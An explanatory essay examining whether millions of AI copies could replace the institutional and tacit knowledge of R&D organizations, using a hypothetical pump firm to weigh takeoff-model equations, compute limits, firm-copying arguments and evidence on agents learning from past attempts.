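# Whether many AI copies can replace the institutional knowledge of research and development organizations

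## The question and its background

Many forecasts of fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) assume that once one AI system can do a researcher's job, its owner can run thousands or millions of copies, and the amount of research should grow in proportion, or nearly so. But research and development (R&D) organizations also depend on a memory of what failed, habits of working together, files, and machines, none of which even a very able new recruit brings along. The question is how far a large number of copies can make up for the lack of them.

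Suppose a firm employs 1,000 engineers to design industrial pumps, and over one weekend its owners replace all of them with a million copies of one excellent AI engineer. Each copy knows the engineering taught in textbooks, papers and manuals, and can write software and run calculations. But the copies' training did not cover anything particular to the firm, such as why it gave up on a lighter casing six years ago or which supplier's test certificates need a second look. The copies also can't ask, because the people who could answer are gone.

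### What a copy is

A copy is one running instance of an AI model. Its skills come from the model's weights, the numbers that are fixed by training and determine how the model behaves. When training ends, the developer saves the weights as a file, and every server that runs the model loads that file. In 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in a statement posted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that tens of thousands of identical servers were all running one file that never changed. So a million copies begin with the same skills and the same gaps.

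Copies differ in their context, which is the text and records each one has in view while it works. The context includes instructions, drawings and the results of recent calculations. When the task ends, the context is lost unless somebody saves it, and the weights stay as they were. If one copy spends Monday working out why the lighter casing cracked, the other 999,999 gain nothing from it by default. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, described this limit more generally. It reported that an AI system could use only what its training data contained or what someone supplied for the task, and could not accumulate information or skills over time. Researchers have several ideas for closing that gap, including memory and continual learning (keeping what is learned during a task after it ends).

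Most of the copies in the pump firm would be agents, which can use tools and act over many steps towards a goal. An agent can open the firm's files, run a simulation, order a physical test and write up the result. A copy that doesn't know the firm on Monday can therefore learn about it, and how quickly it learns depends on what there is to read.

*Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, points out that instances have separate contexts and share no memory, and that many of them get a small subtask with no information about where it fits. So a copy at the pump firm lacks not only the firm's history but also any view of what the other copies are doing. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, stresses an advantage instead,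 which is that new copies can start with identical weights and contexts, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education or onboarding. These two observations are compatible. The owners can give the same briefing to a million copies at once, which no human firm can do with its recruits, but the people best placed to write that briefing have already left the firm.

### Institutional and tacit knowledge

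Institutional knowledge is what an organization can do because of its members' experience, working relations, routines, records and equipment. This is wider than what any member could explain to a visitor. A routine here means a settled way in which an organization does a recurring task. The copies' position on the first morning differs a good deal from one of these places to the next:

| Where the knowledge sits | Example from the pump firm | What the copies have of it on Monday |
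| --- | --- | --- |
| People's heads | A designer remembers that the lighter casing cracked in cold weather | Nothing, unless she wrote it down |
| Working relations | A machinist trusts one designer enough to phone her when he cannot make a part as drawn | The machinist still works there, but has no reason yet to phone anyone |
| Routines | Every Thursday the test team goes through new drawings before the workshop sees them | The written procedure, if there is one, without the practice |
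| Records | Drawings, test logs, source code | All of it, once someone grants access |
| Equipment | A test rig that engineers have adjusted over twenty years | A working rig, without the reasons for the adjustments |

AI copies do best with written records. Toner and colleagues quote an account by Anthropic of its own new data scientists, who feed an entire codebase to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to become productive quickly. The agent picks out the relevant notes, explains how the data pipelines depend on one another and shows which sources feed which dashboards. The account comes from the company that sells the product, though people at the workshop confirmed in private that such use was real and widespread. The case is also a favorable one because software companies keep an unusually large share of their work in text, and a new data scientist at Anthropic can still ask a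 colleague about what the notes don't cover.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and may be unable to. Some of it could be written down easily, since the designer could explain the cracked casing in five minutes if anyone asked. Some of it cannot be put into words, such as how a technician can hear that a bearing is about to fail. An interview before the engineers leave would capture much of the first kind but little of the second.

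Tacit knowledge and institutional knowledge overlap, but they are not the same. A firm's test logs are institutional but not tacit. An experienced engineer's sense that a design looks fragile is tacit, but she would take it with her to her next employer, and a good enough AI engineer may well have an equivalent in its weights. The hard part for the copies is know-how that is both tacit and institutional, meaning that nobody wrote it down and it applies only to this firm.

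### Why forecasters count copies

A takeoff model is a mathematical model of how fast AI improves once AI does AI research. It centers on a loop in which better AI supplies more research labor and that labor produces better AI. The number of copies matters because adding copies is the main way the labor grows. If a software improvement halves the computing power that a copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies.

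In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all of AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson estimates that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today, while a company could run thousands or millions of copies. The article likens the change to going from a single family doing all AI research to a city the size of New York. This comparison is about the number of researchers and leaves open what the copies would know about the work already under way.

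The model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts at the point where AI can replace an AI company's whole research staff. It assumes 30 AI copies for each researcher, each as able as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. A company with 1,000 researchers would therefore have 30,000 copies, which together would do as much thinking in a day as 900,000 people, close to the million in the pump firm. Davidson and Houlden suggest that another six years' worth of progress at recent rates could turn 30,000 copies at the level of top experts into 30 million far more capable ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

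An AI that can "replace" every researcher at a company must already have whatever the job requires, including knowledge specific to that company. The model therefore begins after the AI has acquired this knowledge. This is a legitimate way to set up a model, but it leaves unexplained how the AI gets the knowledge. If the knowledge is slow to acquire, either the loop starts later than a test of general skill would suggest, or it starts on time with copies that contribute less than their number implies.

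A similar distinction applies to a milestone called the Automated Coder. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes it as an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a different test, which is whether the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could pass this second test even if the layoffs would hurt it badly, as long as losing the AI would hurt it more. The distinction has some practical importance because the milestone is expected soon. In the Q1 update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid 2028, and AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines again in its next update.

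People at AI companies have similar expectations. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a 60% or greater chance that AI R&D will happen with no humans involved by the end of 2028, a view he calls reluctant. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that many instances of Claude working autonomously might soon compress decades of scientific progress into a few years.

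At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants expected AI research to speed up as AI took over more of it, while others expected a plateau. One reason for doubt was that the tasks AI takes over first may be unusually easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues add that tests of AI rarely include "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions and depend on a lot of context and on dealing with other people. Engineers rely most heavily on their knowledge of the firm in these same tasks, so a high score on the usual tests is weak evidence about whether AI copies can replace that knowledge.

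### Two claims about copies

Someone who believes that a million copies could replace the pump firm's engineers may think that numbers can make up for missing knowledge, or that the knowledge can itself be copied. On the first view, the copies have no record of why the lighter casing failed, but they can find out again by simulating ten thousand casings under every condition they can think of. On the second, one copy interviews the engineers before they leave, reads the archive and works on the firm's projects for a year. If the owners can save what it learned, they can then have a million engineers with a year's experience of the firm.

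The claims about rediscovery and copying can fail separately. Rediscovery works well when the copies can divide up the search and test answers easily, but badly when they have to wait a long time for a result. If the casing cracks only after three winters, a million copies also need three winters to find out, unless they have a simulation good enough to replace the outdoor test. Copying spreads knowledge only if at least one copy already has it, so a million copies of an AI engineer that has never used the test rig have no experience of it.

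*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts the most emphasis on copying but does not separate two claims about it. The first is that AI firms can clone their institutional knowledge, which he writes that human firms cannot do. Patel imagines Google with a million AI software engineers, each the equal of its most celebrated programmers and with their "tacit knowledge intact". Whole teams that work well together could be duplicates of one successful original. The second claim is that a population of millions will innovate more simply because it gets more chances at lucky mistakes and deliberate experiments. This depends on the number of copies, and could be true even if they had no inside knowledge. Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

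Different answers to these claims lead to four views of what copies can replace. Davidson and others who build takeoff models treat copies as added research effort, with each addition counting for somewhat less than the one before. Dwarkesh holds that copying an AI also copies what it has learned, so copying can reproduce an organization's knowledge along with its staff. Economists who study routines hold that the knowledge belongs to the organization and lies in what its members do together, so a copy of any single member would lack it. Trammell argues that research can absorb only so many workers at a time, because the work has to be divided and the results combined, and the tools for doing this take time to improve. If he is right, a million copies with complete knowledge of the pump firm could still be more than the firm could use.

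## The view that copies add up to research effort

The main reason to treat copies as researchers is that there could be so many that each need not be very efficient. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that can train a frontier system can then run a great many copies on the same chips. In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that the number would probably be in the hundreds of thousands, rising to many millions within a few years.

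*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct calculation. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues count that output as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

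This calculation assumes that an expert AI researcher would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do. Eth and Davidson point out that the first AI able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect this requirement to fall after that. Meanwhile, Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of R&D work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

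### The feedback loop as an equation

Suppose AI systems already do all the research at an AI company, and the company's supply of chips stays fixed. Let A be the quality of its AI software and E its research effort. Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists often apply to innovation:

(1/A) · dA/dt = E^λ · A^(−β)

The left-hand side is the growth rate of software quality. The parallelization exponent λ determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

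Better software also means more researchers, because each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run proportionally more copies. Research effort is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA for some constant k, and substituting this into the equation gives:

(1/A) · dA/dt = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If r = λ/β is greater than 1, the exponent on A is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. If r is below 1, growth slows down, and if r is exactly 1, software keeps growing at a constant exponential rate.

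Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four AIs need four and a half months to write. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the number of papers needed grows by only half each time, the second doubling takes three papers, which two AIs write in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

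The view can hold even if research gets harder and a million copies contribute less than a million people would. Research gets harder in both of Eth and Davidson's examples. Progress accelerates as long as the difficulty less than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

Taken literally, the accelerating example reaches infinite progress after eight months. Nobody in this debate expects this, since there must be some limit to how good software can get on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden set the limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can automate AI research, and make r fall steadily to zero as software approaches that limit.

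### Estimates of r

Forecasters can estimate r before anyone has automated research. If software quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the equation implies that r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. A field in which software quality doubled 14 times while the number of researchers doubled 10 times would have an r of 1.4.

This is also the central estimate for computer vision by the research group Epoch AI, on which Eth and Davidson rely, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Estimates also exceed 1 outside software. Davidson earlier estimated about 7 for computing hardware, though he and Eth think that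 may be somewhat too high.

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals begin at 0.38, 0.73 and 1.07, so only the third excludes a fizzle. Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

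Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it for conditions after automation:

| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
| --- | --- |
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools bring further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
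| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the result and a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate at first. The adjustments matter more than the data point they start from, and several are guesses. For example, their model gives computing power for experiments the same weight as thinking, yet they lower r by only a quarter when that computing power stops growing. They reason that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies can't run more of those than they could before. If they had halved r at this step and kept the later adjustments in proportion, they would have ended at 0.8, which is too low for progress to accelerate.

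The underlying data are also weak. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the authors who publish in a field. Chan and colleagues point out that this count misses ideas from neighboring fields if the field is defined too narrowly and includes irrelevant people if it is defined too broadly. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power, which would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the initial training, which would make r too low. They also measure how efficiently developers can train AI, but the number of copies depends on how efficiently developers can run it.

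r could plausibly be above or below 1. The Forethought estimates and those of Chan and colleagues are not independent, because they use similar proxies and Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors.

### More than one loop

Progress in other fields can help software research sustain the acceleration. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors leads within six years to a mathematical singularity, the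 point at which the modeled quantities become infinite.

This makes the case for acceleration less dependent on the exact value of r for software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop alone roughly a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration, compared with 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop. But the chip loops involve factories, so they are slower and involve much more of the know-how that the pump firm lost with its engineers.

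Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that explosive growth can still happen while there are tasks AI cannot yet do, if automation keeps advancing fast enough. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold progress back. Tasks that depend on an organization's unwritten knowledge seem like good candidates to stay hard to automate.

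### What a sudden jump in numbers is worth

An estimate of r does not reveal λ, because the historical growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to β. A high λ with a high β fits the same history as a low λ with a low β. But if a company adds a huge number of copies all at once, the immediate effect depends on λ alone. With nothing else changing, multiplying the number of researchers by N multiplies the pace of progress by N^λ:

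| λ | 50 times as many researchers | A million times as many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 4.8 times the pace | 250 times |
| 0.6 (Davidson and Houlden) | 10.5 times | 4,000 times |
| 0.7 | 15.5 times | 15,800 times |
| 1.4 (average from Chan and colleagues) | 240 times | 250 million times |

At λ = 0.4, a million-fold increase in researchers cuts the average researcher's contribution to one four-thousandth of what it was. The total is still 250 times as large, which is why people who hold this view aren't much troubled by waste. The bottom row is implausible as a forecast of a sudden jump, since it would mean that researchers become more productive as their number grows. Chan and colleagues use its value of λ to work out how the loop accelerates, and they warn that such models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labor. Economists have tested the models on inputs growing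 by a few percent a year. Trammell's main complaint is that the equation puts no limit on how much work can go on in parallel.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, lists measuring the returns to research "off the balanced growth path" as work still to be done. On a balanced growth path, everything grows at a steady rate. A company that replaced a staff of 1,000 with a million copies over a weekend would be very far from that path.

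The jump also strongly affects the results in Davidson and Houlden. They treat having 30 copies per researcher differently from having each copy think 30 times as fast. Extra copies face two penalties, one for working in parallel and one for sharing a fixed amount of computing power, so they raise the pace by a factor of only 2.8. Faster thinking avoids the parallel penalty and raises the pace by a factor of 5.5. Together, the two provide 900 times as much thinking but only about 15 times the pace, and most of that increase comes from speed.

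Davidson and Houlden compare this figure with estimates from other methods. In a survey, five AI researchers gave direct estimates that implied software progress would be about 10 times faster. When the same researchers estimated the separate sources of the gain, their answers implied a speed-up of 28 times. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

In their median case, progress accelerates only a little after the jump. Each doubling of software at first takes about 97% as long as the one before, compared with 76% in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, and r soon falls below 1 as software approaches its limits. The fast progress therefore comes mostly from the first day's increase in research effort. If the copies add less effort than assumed on that day, progress is slower throughout the forecast.

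### The slow company

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland consider the reverse of automation by imagining an AI company with far fewer researchers and far less time than today's leaders, but the same total computing power. This slow company has 500 million chips for about a week, while an ordinary one has 10 million chips for a year. If you expect the slow company to make much less progress, they argue, you should also expect much more progress from an automated company that spreads the same computing over 50 years of researchers' time. Davidson and Houlden suggest a version in which a lab has 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly.

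One reply is that the slow company's losses overstate the automated company's gains. AI companies have organized their work around today's mix of people and chips, and any large change in the mix would cause some disruption. That disruption would add to the slow company's losses from its shortage of labor, and it might reduce the automated company's gains.

In the discussion of *Slow corporations*, a defender of the argument doubted that this penalty is large. The computing power used in AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012, and the field kept advancing as the mix changed. Another participant answered that the scarce input may be experiments close to the size of the largest models, and that the number of these experiments has not grown in the same way. That seems like a fair point, so the thought experiment is a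 good reason to expect some speed-up but a poor guide to its size.

Another asymmetry matters more for institutional knowledge. If the pump firm dismisses 29 of every 30 engineers, it loses their knowledge as well as their labor, but hiring 29 newcomers for every engineer adds a lot of labor and very little knowledge of the firm. Newcomers therefore could not reverse some of the damage we imagine in a shrunken company. This doesn't apply to a company that was always small, or to thinking speed, since an engineer who thinks 30 times faster still knows about the lighter casing. The argument from slow companies is therefore stronger for fast copies than for numerous ones.

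### Limited computing power

The most common objection to this view is that a company with a fixed supply of chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test, because it needs chips both to run the copies and to do experiments.

How serious this is depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists often describe this with a formula that combines research labor L and computing power C, here with equal weights:

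R = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is close to zero, more labor always helps, with diminishing returns, as in Davidson and Houlden's model. A negative ρ puts a ceiling on how much labor can raise R. With ρ = −0.2 and both inputs starting at 1, R can never exceed 32, however much labor a company adds. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson says that under this assumption an unlimited supply of godlike AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

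He doubts that ρ is that low. The ratio of labor to computing power in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude, and if the two were such poor substitutes, a shortage of one should have halted progress by now. In the comments on the post, he calls this objection to the simple formula "pretty compelling", but concedes that it is weaker if the second input is the number of near-frontier experiments.

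That version of the objection is also harder to answer. Suppose useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. A more efficient algorithm reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also allows larger or better models, and the experiments have to keep up with them. Chan and colleagues report that under this assumption the limited data available point against an intelligence explosion from software alone.

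Experiments may not have to grow like this. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early and work more on prompting and tools, which need few chips. All of this would get more research out of a fixed supply of chips, but nobody knows how much more. The pump firm's test rig limits research as chips do, because a million engineers sharing one rig will mostly be waiting for it.

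Training time could also set the pace, however many copies a company has, because frontier training runs can take three months or more. When Davidson and Houlden let the AI use some of its software gains to shorten these runs, their results barely changed. Ord, however, treats the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes as pivotal in his 2026 analysis of the mathematics. He finds that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to reach than the economic models suggest, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

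### Smarter AI and more copies

AI systems can get smarter as well as more numerous, so Davidson and Houlden convert gains in capability into an equivalent number of copies. In their model, software has "doubled" if it can run twice as many copies or has improved in some other way that is equally useful. Small machine learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is as useful as about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2, which is why r doubles at that step of their estimate. If they count only the efficiency of running copies, r is between about 1 and 2 before the reductions for fixed hardware.

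Chan and colleagues suggest that even a very large number of mediocre researchers might be unable to do what one genius can. This is an objection to measuring research effort by counting copies, but not to fast progress, since capability gains would then matter more than the models assume. The effect of capability could be large. In a comparison that Davidson and Houlden take from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by AI Futures Project, an AI that matches top humans at coding speeds up progress 5 times, while one that also matches the best human researchers speeds it up 417 times.

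The AI Futures Model treats coding and research judgment separately. Copies supply coding labor, which combines with computing power to determine how many experiments a company can run. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results, multiplies what the company gains from each experiment. Without better taste, extra copies soon run into the limit on experiments. This approach is more realistic than treating research effort as a single quantity, but taste is difficult to measure, and Cunningham and colleagues list modeling it as work still to be done.

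Research taste in this sense also includes some institutional knowledge. A researcher may avoid an experiment because she understands the theory better than her colleagues, or because she remembers that the company tried it last spring and a data error ruined the result. Better training could give every copy her understanding of the theory, but the copies could learn about the earlier attempt only from the company.

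### Where institutional knowledge hides

The models have no term for institutional knowledge, but their estimates include its effects. The researchers in the historical data joined existing organizations, where they had colleagues to ask, code to read and projects that someone had already chosen. Their numbers also grew gradually enough for each group to learn from the one before. When forecasters estimate the effect of doubling the number of researchers, they are measuring what researchers achieve under these conditions, and they then apply the result to AI copies.

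Proponents of this view have a good reply if the missing knowledge only makes each copy less productive by some fixed proportion. Suppose a copy without inside knowledge is a tenth as productive as an experienced researcher. This lowers the constant k in the equation, but λ, β and r stay the same. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, the pace of progress would fall by roughly half. A company could make up for this with ten times as many copies, and a feedback loop that would have accelerated without this loss of productivity would still accelerate.

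The answer changes if knowledge is a separate input that more copies cannot replace. Suppose research effort is N^a · K^(1−a), where N is the number of copies and K is the organization's knowledge. N and K grew together in the historical data, so the estimates of r include the effect of both, even though they are treated as the effect of N alone. If a company now multiplies N while K stays fixed, progress accelerates only if a · r > 1. With r = 1.2, it does not accelerate if the weight on knowledge, 1 − a, is more than about 17%. With the average values from Chan and colleagues, the threshold is about 28%. Neither they nor the Forethought reports estimate this weight, so the calculation shows only that a fairly modest role for institutional knowledge could prevent acceleration.

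K would not stay fixed for long, because the copies would learn about the company as they worked. If they saved what they learned and every new copy started with it, knowledge could grow along with research effort, and the original condition would apply again. But extra copies would not speed up learning anything that takes a fixed time to find out, such as whether a casing survives three winters.

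## The view that copying an AI copies the organization's knowledge

In the 2025 essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Dwarkesh describes a firm whose AI copies save what they learn and pass it on. He assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, and is 25% confident that firms would work as he describes once such AI exists.

### From copied experts to copied firms

Dwarkesh first argues in the essay that a firm that can run thousands of copies can afford to spend a great deal on training the original. He expects this training to cover every system and codebase the firm uses. The pump firm would pay only once to train an engineer who knows why the lighter casing failed.

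Copying then extends from individuals to teams and then to management. Copies of one AI chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer. The copies would all have the same goals, which would remove the principal-agent problem (employees pursuing goals other than their employer's). Some routines in human firms exist to deal with that problem, so an AI firm might not need to reproduce them.

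But a firm that only made copies would never know more than the original did. Dwarkesh adds merging, in which a central AI learns from everything its copies see, much as Tesla's driving software learns from millions of cars. The copies could send the central AI written summaries or their internal representations, or the firm could edit the central AI's weights to add a particular insight. The central AI would then send out new specialized copies and absorb what they learned. Dwarkesh draws on Joseph Henrich's work on large, well-connected populations to claim that millions of copies would innovate more.

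Dwarkesh points out that facts take up very little room in a model, but he suspects that tacit knowledge and complex skills take up much more, so copies would specialize in them instead of each carrying everything. If so, the knowledge that is hardest to write down would also take the most room to include in every copy.

The last step is to copy whole firms and let the market select among them. A successful AI hardware company could become the template for a hundred others in different industries.

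The essay supports the pump firm's owners less than it may seem to. Dwarkesh notes that General Motors could clone engineers as skilled as Tesla's and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving behind it. Even in his account, knowledge specific to a firm stays scarce, and the pump firm's owners can copy only an outsider who lacks that knowledge.

### Why human firms can't copy themselves

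The idea of selecting among duplicated firms comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen asks why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over one industry after another. Large differences in efficiency between companies persist for a long time, so the best ones would be worth copying. He answers that evolution needs replication, variation and selection, and companies lack replication. They differ from one another and the bad ones go bankrupt, but a new company started by a large one may have none of what made its parent good.

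Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an older version of this argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), using Price's equation from evolutionary biology:

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

A trait spreads if those who have it leave more offspring than average and the offspring inherit it. If each spin-off keeps half of what set its parent apart, only about 6% is left after four generations, so later improvements have almost nothing to build on. DNA copying is far more reliable, with about one error per 100 million bases in each generation.

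Storing a firm as files would solve the problem of inheritance, but selection would still be slow. Branwen points out that bankruptcy provides a single bit of feedback on millions or billions of decisions, so owners learn very little from it about which ones were wrong. If the owners of an automated pump firm duplicated it a hundred times and kept the most profitable versions, they would preserve good routines without understanding them, along with a lot of useless ones. Branwen thinks most traditional practices are worthless where feedback is slow and noisy. If that is also true of companies, some of what the pump engineers knew wasn't worth copying.

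His claim about replication is too strong if it means that human firms can't copy anything, since retail chains open many very similar shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to instruct its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company could copy this part of its know-how because it had turned it into explicit instructions.

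### Turning local knowledge into records

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use the cookie company as an early example of something they expect AI to make much more common. Their chapter, for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, revisits Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning. Hayek held that no planner could gather the necessary knowledge, because much of it is local, specific to the moment or hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this objection by turning tacit knowledge into data that a firm can store and copy, and by letting one decision-maker take in far more information.

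Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each manager has a café and knowledge of how to run it, and neither is worth anything without the other. If the knowledge can't leave the manager's head, the manager should own the café, because ownership gives her a stronger incentive to learn what the neighborhood likes. If AI can record the knowledge, headquarters can own both and coordinate the cafés. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

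m > 1 + 3s

where m is how many times more productive a manager's investment becomes when headquarters runs the cafés together, and s is the share of its value that she could realize alone. With s at 20%, coordination has to make investments more than 1.6 times as productive.

The threshold also depends on how much information headquarters can process. In a version with 100 managers and the same s, it is about 1.2 if headquarters can process information from every site, but 2.4 if it can process information from only half of them.

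This account explains well why firms would want to record their employees' knowledge, but it fits research less well than retail. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI does worse in rare situations with little data, and that local decisions may have an advantage in periods of innovation or uncertainty, though they expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves. R&D organizations face innovation or uncertainty most of the time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also assume that the recording works, which is the main doubt at the pump firm. Engineers who expect a record of their know-how to replace them have little reason to help make it good.

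### An AI that works things out for itself

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the more radical claim that a good enough AI would not need anyone to assemble this knowledge for it. Eight billion people share basically the same brain design, and when one of them wants to do industrial design or operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot, that person figures out how. Byrnes expects a single future AI design, which would work differently from today's language models, to do the same without a separate development project for each job. He guesses that once this kind of AI did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research.

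People who are optimistic about language models have replied that if other AIs can quickly and cheaply build a training course for a job, the result is the same as if the AI had learned the job unaided. Byrnes answers that to train a language model to run a restaurant, for example, developers might collect emails and files from many successful restaurant owners, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practice in. This is often slow or expensive, and it is impossible if the necessary data don't exist. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much data a learner needs, and a firm with one test rig and twenty years of patchy records can't supply much.

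But even a very fast learner needs something to learn from. Byrnes imagines AIs that have never heard of cryptocurrency spending a day reading about it and playing with the code, and then understanding it better than any human expert. That works because cryptocurrency is well documented and anyone can test the code on a computer. The reason the pump firm abandoned its lighter casing may be known only to a designer who has left. Such an AI might well guess the reason from the drawings, but if it couldn't, it would have to ask her or test another casing.

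### How a copy could acquire the knowledge

Copying spreads only what an AI already knows, so the firm first has to get its knowledge into at least one copy. It then has to store that knowledge in a form that lets other copies perform about as well as the one that learned it. If different copies learn different things, the firm also has to combine what they learned without losing much of it. A copy could get the knowledge by reading records in its context, using notes from earlier copies, retraining on the firm's records and experience, or receiving another copy's internal states.

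AI models can already read an organization's records, but only a limited amount at once. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the limit for leading models at roughly 200,000 to 1 million tokens, or between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages. Twenty years of drawings and test logs would probably not fit, so a copy would have to search for the relevant parts.

A firm can also keep what copies work out for themselves, by saving the records of past sessions and showing them to later copies. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared this method with updating the weights. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, a series of tasks in each of four environments, 109 tasks in total, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. In one condition the model saw its own successful attempts at earlier tasks. In another,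 reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) adjusted a small set of added weights. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Environment | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One code repository | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| One suite of apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Simulated laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| One financial database | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
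| Mean | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

So even a small model can learn a good deal about a particular workplace from a few dozen tasks. With past attempts in context, it needed fewer exploratory searches, but on the database it increasingly submitted answers without first running a query. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking and kept the number of searches low. However, another way of updating the weights, used without past attempts in context, slightly lowered the average, to 27.1%. All four environments grade answers automatically, which makes them much easier to learn from than a pump that may not fail until its third winter.

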